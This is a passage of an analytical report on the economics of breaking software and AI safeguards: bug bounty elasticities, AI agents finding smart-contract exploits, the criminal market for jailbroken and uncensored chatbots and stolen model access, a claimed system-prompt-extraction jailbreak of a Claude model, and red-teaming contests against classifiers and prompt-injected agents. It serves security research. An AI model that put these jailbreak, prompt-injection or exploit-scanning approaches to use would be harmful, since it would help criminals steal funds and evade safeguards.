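Wang and colleagues used the average reward Google actually paid because few reports earn the posted maximum. Reviewers pay less for attacks that work only under limited conditions and for poorly written reports. Using the posted maximum would lower the Tier 0 elasticity from 7 to about 4, because the top posted reward rose by 222% while the average Tier 0 payment rose by only 124%.

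The average payment also depends on which flaws people report. Suppose a programme receives 90 minor flaws at $500 each and 10 serious ones at $10,000 each. The average payment is $1,450. If ten more serious flaws arrive, the average rises to about $2,230, even though the company has not changed its rates. This may have happened in the two comparison programmes, where the average payment rose by 76% although posted rewards stayed much the same. The overall elasticity of 0.21 may therefore understate how strongly people responded to the new rates.

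In a simple before-and-after comparison, an existing trend could also look like an effect of the money, so Wang and colleagues fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the increase. A regression discontinuity design tests for a sudden jump between the two lines, while a regression kink design tests for a change in slope. A change in slope might be more realistic here because a flaw can take weeks or months to find.

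The estimated jump for all flaws combined was 13 a month, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. The change in trend was also not clearly different from zero. The evidence was stronger for Tier 0 flaws, which had a jump of about two a month and a steeper trend afterwards. High-merit reports had a steeper trend but no clear jump, and high-severity flaws had neither. The two comparison programmes had no significant increase in any type of flaw, but two are too few for a formal test.

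Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, with similar rates and its own publicity. Wang and colleagues counted the two together in their main results. When they removed the cloud flaws, which had made up roughly 40% of the total before the split, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 flaws and high-merit reports remained.

The team ended the main study in December 2024 because AI tools for finding flaws became more widespread in 2025 and several other companies raised their own rewards. The total number of flaws kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit reports seemed to taper off later in the year, possibly because people had already found the easier flaws. If so, a higher payoff brings forward discoveries that would have come later anyway, and the response over several years is smaller than in the first six months.

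### Who found the extra flaws

A larger reward could attract more people or change what existing participants work on. At Google, the number of newcomers did not rise noticeably after rewards increased, but a few newcomers were highly productive. People who had reported flaws before July 2024 found fewer in total afterward, but they accounted for much of the increase in high-value flaws.

The veterans seem to have moved away from ordinary targets. The share of flaws found in Tier 2, which covers normal Google applications, fell from about 29% to 14%. Based on the monthly totals, that is a drop from roughly ten a month to seven. This happened even though Google had also raised the rewards for these targets, from $31,337 to $75,000 for the worst type of flaw. Unless the change only reflects relabelling, people responded to how much one target paid compared with another.

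Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing two kinds of bug hunter. Incidental hunters find flaws while using a product or searching as a hobby, and report them if the reward makes writing them up worthwhile. Professional hunters do the work for income and go where the pay is best. Most hunters are incidental, which would explain why higher rewards increase the total number of reports so little. The few professionals, however, can find the most important flaws.

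Some of the strong newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, since Google's was the only large one known to have raised its rewards in this period. If every company had tripled its rewards at once, each would probably have gained less. An elasticity for a single programme therefore includes both new effort and effort taken from elsewhere, and the study cannot separate the two.

### Estimates from HackerOne

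Research on other companies' programmes also finds that larger bounties bring in only slightly more reports. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) analysed more than 50,000 valid reports made between August 2014 and January 2020 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for others. It estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, meaning that a 10% larger bounty would bring in about 1% to 2% more valid reports.

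In their main regressions, an increase of one in the natural logarithm of the bounty went with 0.68 to 0.79 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four a month, so the upper figure gives

elasticity = 0.79 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.20.

Sridhar and Ng think this is probably an underestimate, because they could not control for how serious each flaw was. They also dealt with reverse causation for only some of their variables. For example, they used the number of publicised data breaches to isolate changes in how many companies joined HackerOne, but had no similar method for the bounty. If companies pay more when flaws become harder to find, the effect of the bounty will look smaller than it is.

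The HackerOne managers they consulted thought that the size of the reward mattered least to beginners and most to the best hackers. The later evidence from Google is consistent with this.

Sridhar and Ng also found that financial firms received about two fewer reports a month than otherwise similar companies, though they treat the industry estimates as tentative. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, had suggested that flaws in some industries are easier to turn into money illegally, so fewer are reported to the company. Access to a bank account, for example, can be worth far more than a stolen social media login. Banks may also have better security, and so fewer flaws to find. A low number of reports therefore doesn't by itself show that a bank is secure.

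Flaws also get harder to find as a programme ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of the launch and then fell roughly in proportion to

1 ÷ t^0.4,

where t is the time since launch. By the tenth week, a programme would be receiving about 40% as many reports as in the first. If e is about 0.3, as for all flaws at Google, the company would have to pay roughly 20 times as much to make up for that decline.

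Average rewards rose as people found more flaws, but an individual hunter's chance of finding another fell faster. Hunters therefore tended to move to newly launched programmes, and each launch in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to each existing programme.

Maillart and colleagues also illustrate how a raw correlation can mislead. Programmes with higher bounties received more reports, but the association vanished when the analysis controlled for fixed differences between programmes, such as reputation. However, this second analysis had little chance of detecting an effect because they had assumed that each programme's average bounty stayed constant over time.

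Bug hunters say that money matters. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 159 hunters rated 54 factors that might affect their work. They rated rewards and the chance to learn as the most important benefits, and reputation as one of the least important. When choosing between programmes, they cared most about scope (which systems they were allowed to test). These findings are compatible with a low elasticity, because a hunter may refuse to work for nothing and still not work twice as hard for twice the money, particularly if another programme has more systems to search.

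### Attackers who avoid work

A bug bounty pays only for flaws the company does not already know about. Criminals can keep using an old attack for as long as it works, so they may respond to money differently from bounty hunters.

Allodi and Massacci's *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* gives an earlier version of the model from the first section, in which attackers put off building a new attack while the old one still pays. In an invented example, there are a million computers, each worth 10 cents to whoever controls it. The attacker's current method works on 800,000 of them, and a new one would work on 900,000 but cost $30,000 to build. The new attack would bring in $90,000 on its own, but only $10,000 more than the old one, so the attacker waits. Once software updates leave the old method working on fewer than 600,000 computers, building the new attack becomes profitable.

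If each computer were worth 20 cents instead, the attacker would switch once the old method worked on fewer than 750,000 computers. How many days sooner that happens depends on how fast people install updates.

Allodi and Massacci tested the idea on records from Symantec's security software for 2009 to 2012, covering 120 flaws in 48 products. The great majority of attacks on any one version of a product used a single flaw, and a new attack took about two years to largely replace an old one. New attacks followed the pace of software updates more closely than the time since a flaw became known.

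In the later study, Allodi and colleagues made the predictions more specific. After one attack on a computer, the next attack should usually use the same flaw. Sometimes it should use a different flaw in another version of the software, but almost never a different flaw in the same version, because that would take more work without reaching new victims. They also expected mass attackers to choose flaws that are easy to exploit. Their data supported these predictions.

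A serious flaw can therefore stay unused for years even when criminals could make money from it, because they are already making money another way. The delay does not mean that the flaw is hard to exploit. The result applies only to attackers who want as many victims as possible. Allodi and Massacci's model leaves out attackers who need to get into one particular company and so cannot switch to easier victims.

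### Whether richer smart contracts fell sooner

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. Many of them hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Anyone can look up how much a contract holds and often read its code. If the rules contain a mistake, an attacker may be able to withdraw everything, so the attacker payoff is known almost to the dollar. With most other software, outsiders can only guess what a flaw is worth to a criminal.

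In a project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For 48 contracts exploited since the start of 2025, they compared the amount stolen with the time from the contract's release to the attack. If larger payoffs strongly sped up attacks, the correlation should have been clearly negative. It was 0.195 on a linear scale and −0.042 on a logarithmic one, so there was essentially no relationship. One contract lost $9.6 million within about two and a half hours of its release, but other large thefts came much later.

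With only 48 contracts, the true logarithmic correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.2, so payoff could still have a moderate effect. The list also excludes contracts that were never robbed, which could hide such an effect.

Another problem is that Xiao and colleagues measured the value at the time of the theft. Contracts that survive longer have more time to collect deposits, so they look more valuable, which could hide a tendency for rich contracts to be broken sooner. An attacker who finds a flaw early might also wait for the balance to grow, at the risk that someone else finds it first. A better analysis would track the daily balance of every contract, including the unbroken ones, and check whether the risk of theft rises with the balance. Blockchains record all the necessary data except whether an unbroken contract has a flaw.

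The researchers also found almost no correlation between how much a contract lost and how complicated its code was. This makes it less likely that valuable contracts were harder to understand, although their owners could still have paid for more careful checks.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, measured how long flaws stayed open. They replayed real attacks against earlier copies of the blockchain to find when each would first have worked. Of the 18 flaws used to calculate their percentages, 15 had been open for more than an hour before the real attack. They also report that half stayed open for more than 24 days, but their simulation results fit 24 hours much better. In those simulations, about half the flaws were still unexploited if a defender started looking a day late, and about 39% if the defender started a week late.

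These times are short compared with the two years mass attackers took to replace an old attack on ordinary software. Thieves can't keep reusing an old attack on smart contracts, since each contract holds its own money and a thief can usually empty it only once. The money is also visible and easy to collect. But the sample is tiny and again leaves out the contracts that nobody robbed.

### What AI agents can earn by scanning contracts

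AI agents have made it cheap to search for these flaws. Xiao and colleagues first tested ten AI models on their 405 contracts, using simulated copies of the blockchain. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 contracts, worth $550 million in simulated thefts. The researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, because the models were less likely to have read about those attacks in training. Three models together broke 19 of these contracts, worth up to $4.6 million, and two contracts made up 92% of that value.

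These totals do not show that scanning is profitable, because everyone already knew that the contracts had flaws. A real attacker has to search many sound ones too. In October 2025 the researchers therefore ran two models on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws, all with at least $1,000 available to trade. Each model found the same number of new flaws, two, worth $3,694 in total. Running the cheaper model, GPT-5, cost $3,476:

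| | Per contract scanned | Per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.22 | $1,738 |
| Revenue | $1.30 | $1,847 |
| Profit | $0.08 | $109 |

The first flaw would have earned a thief about $2,500 in October and nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money, but apparently nobody used it. A real attacker independently exploited the second flaw four days after the AI agents found it, and took about $1,000. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but here the larger payoff did not lead to an earlier attack.

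Gervais and Zhou worked out how much a contract has to hold before scanning pays. Their agent, A1, could use any of six AI models and made up to five attempts at an attack, learning from each failure. It succeeded on 17 of 27 contracts in a standard test set, or 63%. The average cost of a run ranged from about 3 cents with the cheapest models to $3.59 with the best one. Their formula for the expected profit is

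profit per contract = share of contracts with a flaw × chance of finishing in time × chance of a working attack × revenue − cost of the scan.

If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, they estimate that an attacker breaks even when a successful attack earns $6,000. A defender needs $60,000. A simplified calculation, which assumes that the agent always finishes in time, comes close to the first figure:

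$3.59 ÷ (0.001 × 0.63) ≈ $5,700.

The attacker keeps everything the contract pays out, while the defender, here an outsider who reports the flaw, receives a bounty. If the bounty is a tenth of the money at risk, the contract has to hold ten times as much for the defender to profit from the same scan as it does for the attacker, or about $57,000. Scanning contracts that hold amounts between the two thresholds is therefore profitable for thieves but not for bounty hunters. In Xiao and colleagues' scan, a 10% bounty on both flaws would have brought in $369, barely a tenth of the cost of finding them.

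The gap is much smaller for the contract's owner. An owner who would bear the whole loss can compare the cost of a scan with the full balance, as the attacker does, and can run the scan before releasing the contract. However, the money often belongs to the contract's users, so an owner might still spend too little on scanning.

Finding a flaw is also easier for AI agents than repairing it. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on past attacks against smart contracts. The best success rate was 43.7% for producing a working attack and 23.4% for writing a repair. The strongest attacker made $57.4 million in simulated profit from 200 known cases, at an average cost of $2.39 per case.

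The thresholds are falling as models improve. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a model had to process for each successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of a scan fell by the same proportion and nothing else changed, the attacker's break-even point would drop from $6,000 to about $1,800. Attackers could then afford to scan nearly every contract that holds a meaningful sum. A contract's balance would still help predict whether anyone attacks it, but among contracts worth scanning, the time to break would depend mostly on how hard the flaw is to find.

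## The market in jailbroken AI models

A jailbreak makes money only when someone uses the model's answers in another crime or sells the jailbreak to someone who will, whereas a flaw in a smart contract can let a thief take money directly. Prices in the jailbreak market are therefore one of the few public indications of the monetary value of breaking an AI safeguard.

Some sellers offer jailbreak prompts, which the buyer pastes into an ordinary chatbot. Others sell subscriptions to "uncensored" chatbots that supposedly answer anything. There is also a large trade in stolen or pooled access, which lets buyers use commercial models at a discount through other people's accounts or free credits. This access need not involve a jailbreak.

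### The first services, in 2023

For *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 malicious AI services for sale, the first advertised in April 2023. They also found 198 free ones on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can build a chatbot.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, seven by buying them and two as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, which cost €109, €90 and $199 a month, but never received access. The table shows the nine they tested. The last column is the share of requests for malicious code that produced a program that compiled and evaded antivirus scanners.

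| Service | Advertised price | Underlying model or method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 63% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Uncensored version of Llama 2 | 21% |
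| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did much worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Even the better services had limits. The researchers asked all nine for programs to attack two known software flaws, and 22 of the resulting programs compiled, but none of those worked. In a separate test, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from other sources.

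Four of the nine services ran on models that Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored, including two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. These four had an average success rate of 47%, compared with 25% for the other five, which had to get past a model's safeguards. Developers of the free chatbots also favored easier targets. Of the 198 chatbots, 174 used GPT-3.5 and only six used the more capable GPT-4. The researchers think this was partly because GPT-3.5 had no query limit and many more jailbreaks were already circulating for it.

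WormGPT is the only service whose sales the researchers could trace. Its two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. Its maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid, but also said, "I don't do this for money." The income shows that people would pay for the promise of an unrestricted model, but they may not have received one, since the researchers paid and got nothing.

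The income also did not come from breaking a safeguard, because the original WormGPT ran on a model with no refusal training. It was an open model from the research group EleutherAI, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

### Uncensored chatbots in 2025 and 2026

WormGPT closed in August 2023, but other sellers kept using the name. The Record describes two later versions, one built on xAI's model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral. Such services typically cost €60 to €100 a month in 2025, and some sellers offered a private set-up for €5,000.

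Xanthorox was a criminal AI service sold at the top of the market, for $300 a month. Its maker announced it in October 2024 and began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It supposedly ran on the seller's own machines, but Ciancaglini and Sancho concluded in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models, probably including Google's Gemini. They found no criminal service in 2025 that ran on a model its sellers had built themselves.

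Kriminal, a chatbot that appeared in 2026, had five tiers, from free to $99 a month, with the cheapest paid tier at $12.99. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by the security firm ThreatDown, reports that the code of Kriminal's website lists Grok as the main engine for all chats, with Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 for specialised tasks and Anthropic's Claude for long documents. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was Grok 4. These findings contradict the operators' advertisement on a cybercrime network, which described Kriminal as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

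The code listed versions of Grok 3, so the two pieces of evidence point to the same developer but not the same model. The evidence for Claude is weaker. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that it comes only from the code, which does not show how Kriminal got access. The Grok, Llama and Mistral versions in the code dated from late 2024 and early 2025 and were well behind the best models of August 2026, although ThreatDown calls Kriminal a source of "frontier AI". ThreatDown did not publish a figure for how often Kriminal answered harmful requests.

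Kriminal's website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if both numbers are true, users sent only about eight messages each on average. At Kriminal's rate of 10 cents a message, the messages would have brought in $1,840, though subscribers who rarely used the service would add to that.

A leak gives a better idea of how many people pay. Researchers from the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of another "hacker AI", Kommersant reported in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. The service was an open Mistral model instructed to act as an unrestricted AI, and it mostly retold publicly available articles. Some of its advertised features did not exist.

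Kommersant gives a price range of $60 to $700 for such services. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50. Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8* describes MessiahGPT, which in August 2026 offered 50 free queries and paid plans from $8 a month.

### Stolen and pooled access

Heavy use of a commercial model can cost thousands of dollars, so a stolen account can be valuable even with all the model's safeguards in place. *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025), by the security firm Sysdig, describes a server that passed customers' requests to commercial models using dozens of other people's access keys. Customers paid $30 for 30 days of access.

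Sysdig captured the server's usage log, which covered four and a half days and 132,651 prompts. The server's software valued this usage at $21,868 by pricing every token (a word or part of a word) as customer input. Tokens the model writes cost more, so Sysdig averaged the input and output prices and estimated the value at almost $50,000.

The higher figure is probably far too high. Averaging the prices assumes that half of the roughly 16,700 tokens logged per prompt were the model's reply, which would make each reply about 6,000 words long. The true value was probably much closer to $22,000, which still comes to more than $140,000 a month. With a hypothetical 500 customers, the server's operator would have earned $15,000 a month, about a tenth of what the account owners were losing.

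*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) traced a larger reselling business. Cohen and Fogel's company, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. They linked part of this activity to a marketplace called silver.inc, which sold access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40–60%.

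The 35,000 sessions were attacks on decoys. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed to be looking for ways into company networks. The count is good evidence that criminals constantly search for unprotected AI servers, but it doesn't show how much access silver.inc sold or what it earned.

Discounts seem to have been larger later in 2026. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports 70–90% off normal subscription prices. One reseller, Poison Claude, pooled free credits from Amazon's cloud service to sell access to Claude models. Its operators accidentally exposed data showing nearly 900 active users. *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (IT之家, 2026), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that Google's researchers saw discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6.

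*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of AI access, reports that many of them sold buyers a different model from the one they advertised.

Many buyers also have no interest in breaking safeguards for profit. Sysdig found communities that used stolen access for role-playing and sexual content, and Kirk thinks people in China very probably use unofficial routes to reach American models they cannot buy directly. Demand for stolen access is therefore a poor measure of demand for jailbreaks.

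Cheap accounts make jailbreaking easier, though. According to IT之家, some sellers replace banned logins for free, which removes most of the delay a ban would cause. Some stolen accounts may also have weaker safeguards. One tool Sysdig found for checking stolen Microsoft accounts recorded whether content filtering was on.

### How far to trust security firms' figures

Most of the recent evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these threats and benefit if the threats look serious. Their technical findings can still be sound, and few others examine criminal services closely. But they often take prices from adverts, which show only what sellers hope to charge. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes its prices as "indicative, not definitive" because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them.

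Estimates of losses need even more caution. An appendix to Sysdig's report gives estimates that the company got from ChatGPT for the cost of running stolen models around the clock, including $583,200 a month for GPT-4.

Academic researchers are more sceptical about how much criminals use these products. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026) describes the research on criminals' use of generative AI as "largely speculative". It cites a study of 160 forum threads in which people mostly discussed jailbreaking or using mainstream AI tools, and which showed very little successful use of custom "dark AI" products. The paper's own findings on this point were similar.

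The most reliable figures are those that sellers did not choose to publish, such as WormGPT's payments, the leaked customer records and Poison Claude's exposed user count. They suggest real businesses with hundreds of customers rather than many thousands. There is even less evidence that the products work. Of the chatbots described here, only the nine from 2023 have published success rates. Red Sky Alliance notes that the security firm Trellix reported no tests of MessiahGPT's most dangerous advertised functions and no confirmed attacks that used it.

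### The claimed one-day break of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The next day, a Russian-speaking forum user called d4rm3an announced a jailbreak for it, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*. The user claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer) and used weaknesses in it to get around restrictions on computer security topics. The post included a demonstration and the complete jailbreak.

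If the jailbreak worked, the time to break was at most one day. But ZeroFox, a security firm, did not report testing it, and warns that it cannot always verify its information independently. A model can also reveal its system prompt and still refuse a harmful request, so extracting the prompt does not show that a safeguard was defeated. The user claimed a break on only one subject, and the report contains no evidence that the jailbreak was universal.

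The episode is also weak evidence about money. The user posted the jailbreak for other forum members, which would destroy most of its resale value, as with a game crack. ZeroFox found no offers on Telegram of jailbreaks for Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. It found a seller who claimed on 8 June to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but the seller listed no prices and ZeroFox did not report testing those jailbreaks either.

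The lack of offers doesn't show that Fable 5 was secure. ZeroFox's search ended on 16 June, only a week after the release. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to both models, which would have left sellers with fewer customers. Someone with a working jailbreak might also have kept it private to avoid alerting Anthropic.

### Why sellers can settle for weaker models

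A seller of uncensored answers can use any model whose answers are good enough for the customers, and a less protected one is usually cheaper to keep running. The table uses invented figures to compare an open model with a well-protected commercial one, for a seller whose 200 customers each pay $50 a month. The commercial model's developer blocks the seller's jailbreak twice a month.

| | Open model | Well-protected model |
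|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of running the model | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of replacing blocked jailbreaks | $0 | $10,000 |
| Monthly profit | $9,000 | −$3,000 |

The seller would need $22,000 in revenue, or 440 customers at the same price, to earn the same $9,000 from the well-protected model. A slightly better chatbot is unlikely to attract that many extra customers, especially if most customers are beginners who cannot judge the answers.

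Free models put further downward pressure on prices. Anyone can download an open model, and volunteers publish versions with the refusal training weakened or removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 online collections of such models. In its tests, unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe requests, and modified ones with substantially more. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that developers cannot monitor what people ask these models, because the models run on users' own computers. Sellers have started to advertise unrestricted models as a replacement for jailbreaks. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes one such subscription, Luciferus.

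A phisher who can get a convincing email from an open model gains almost nothing by breaking Claude's safeguards. A strong safeguard could therefore last a long time simply because attackers use other models.

But sellers do sometimes need a better model. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that no uncensored model people could run on their own computers was as powerful as the modified Gemini model that Xanthorox seemed to use. That may be why Xanthorox's maker went to the trouble of using a commercial model, and it could help explain the $300 price. Ciancaglini and Sancho also discuss a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude for espionage. Attackers like these have the skill to make their own jailbreaks and good reason to keep them secret, so their demand would not show up in market prices.

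Market prices are also hard to convert into a cost to break. Schechter's upper bound applies when someone sells a working break of a particular system. A $12.99 subscription to Kriminal buys a share in whatever jailbreaks its operators maintain, mostly against Grok, and says almost nothing about the cost of breaking Claude. (A later section gives measured costs for individual models, and the next covers the bounties that developers pay.)

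The payoff from breaking the best model also shrinks with time. The leaked-code study estimates that open models match closed ones on cyber tasks after 5 to 13 months, according to Kommersant. For those tasks, a criminal who breaks the newest model gains at most about a year's lead over one who waits for a free model of similar ability. If a safeguard holds for that long, much of the financial reason to break it may be gone.

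## Paid contests to break AI safeguards

Prices in the jailbreak market mostly reflect the weakest model that meets the buyer's needs. A contest puts a price on breaking one specific model, which is closer to what a test of attacker payoff needs. AI developers usually give contestants a list of forbidden questions and offer a cash prize for getting the model to answer all of them.

In the table, a full break means that one jailbreak got every question answered. The contests run by the security company Gray Swan are an exception, because they paid for any single violation of a model's rules.

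| Contest | Prize | Who could enter | Effort | Time to first full break | Sum paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first private bounty | Up to $15,000 a report | 405 invited, 183 active | About 4,720 hours | None in two months | $95,000 |
| Anthropic, public demo, February 2025 | $10,000 and $20,000 | Anyone (339 did) | About 3,700 hours | Day six or seven | $55,000 |
| Anthropic, "last-generation" filters | Up to $25,000 | Invited | 695,000 queries | 27 hours of effort (average of four) | Not published |
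| Anthropic, "exchange" filter | Up to $25,000 | Invited | 226,000 queries | 100 hours of effort | Not published |
| Anthropic, "two-stage" filters | Up to $35,000 | Invited | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty | Not published |
| Anthropic, "production-grade" filters | Up to $35,000 | Invited | 198,000 queries, about 1,736 hours | None | Not published |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | $171,800 pool | Anyone (almost 2,000 did) | 1.8 million attempts | Not published, but every model broke | The pool |
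| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 pool | Anyone (464 did) | 272,000 attempts | Not published, but every model broke | The pool |
| Gray Swan, October 2026 | $300,000 pool | Anyone | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 each | Vetted applicants | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | Vetted applicants | Secret | Secret | Secret |
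| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | $50,000 | Vetted applicants | Secret | Secret | Secret |

### Anthropic's classifier contests

Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a prototype in which 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, tried to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

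None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five, and the best contestant reached six by combining several reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because the reward rose with the number of questions answered. About $3,000 of that was for filling in surveys. The rest works out to roughly $20 per hour, or $12 to $28 given the uncertainty in the estimated hours. Skilled security researchers can usually earn much more, so many contestants probably had other reasons to take part or overestimated their chances.

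Contestants also tailored their attacks to the prize rules. Most of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading without really defeating the filters. Contestants earned nothing extra for giving more than half the detail in an answer, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it too strict for a real product.

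The public demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight questions about chemical weapons and a program that graded answers immediately. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on 5 February it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four contestants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later added prizes for the two who had won neither of the original ones.

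In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000 for an invitation-only contest (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give results for four generations of filters tested this way in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the usual detail. The oldest filters had about 19 of these vulnerabilities per million queries, the next two systems about 9, and the newest about 5.

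No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who looked only at the bounty results would have concluded that the system had withstood attempts to find one.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan ran its spring 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Contestants attacked AI agents, which can act through tools such as email and online shops. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes 44 simulated situations in which they tried to make an agent break its instructions, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Contestants won prizes for the number of breaks, for speed and for being first.

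*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that contestants got all 22 models to violate their rules, more than 62,000 times in total. The prize pool comes to about $2.77 per successful attack. This figure doesn't indicate the price of a universal jailbreak, because each successful attack made one agent misbehave in one situation.

A smaller contest in late 2025 better shows how much the safeguard itself matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which tested 13 models against instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. Contestants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. They could not see which model they were attacking, and most models faced a similar number of people. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against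 Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, the first break would take an average of about 12 attempts against Gemini and 200 against Claude, for the same prize.

The contest Gray Swan launched on 20 October 2026 has a $300,000 prize pool and also tests agents against hidden instructions. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI calls the contest the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

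### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's contests provide much less information. In July 2025 the company offered $25,000 for one universal jailbreak that made ChatGPT agent answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes but required that the jailbreak not set off the moderation system.

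The GPT-5.5 contest in April 2026 had the same top prize but only five questions, all on biology, and covered the model only in Codex Desktop (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026)). Halving the number of questions could make the contest much easier to win. If a jailbreak has an independent 80% chance of getting each question answered, it passes a ten-question test 11% of the time and a five-question test 33% of the time. The real questions may have been harder, but changing the rules can matter as much as changing the prize.

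In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcement does not mention an earlier winner, and there appears to be no public report of one. But someone may have won without the public hearing about it, because the rules of the three earlier contests put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Entrants to the new programme must sign one too. OpenAI has not published how many people took part, how long they tried or how close they came.

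The higher reward is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI might have doubled it because nobody had managed a universal jailbreak when the reward was $25,000, because somebody had, or because a jailbreak of a more capable model would do more harm. As with the cryptography prizes, outsiders learn little from an unclaimed reward unless they know how hard people tried to win it.

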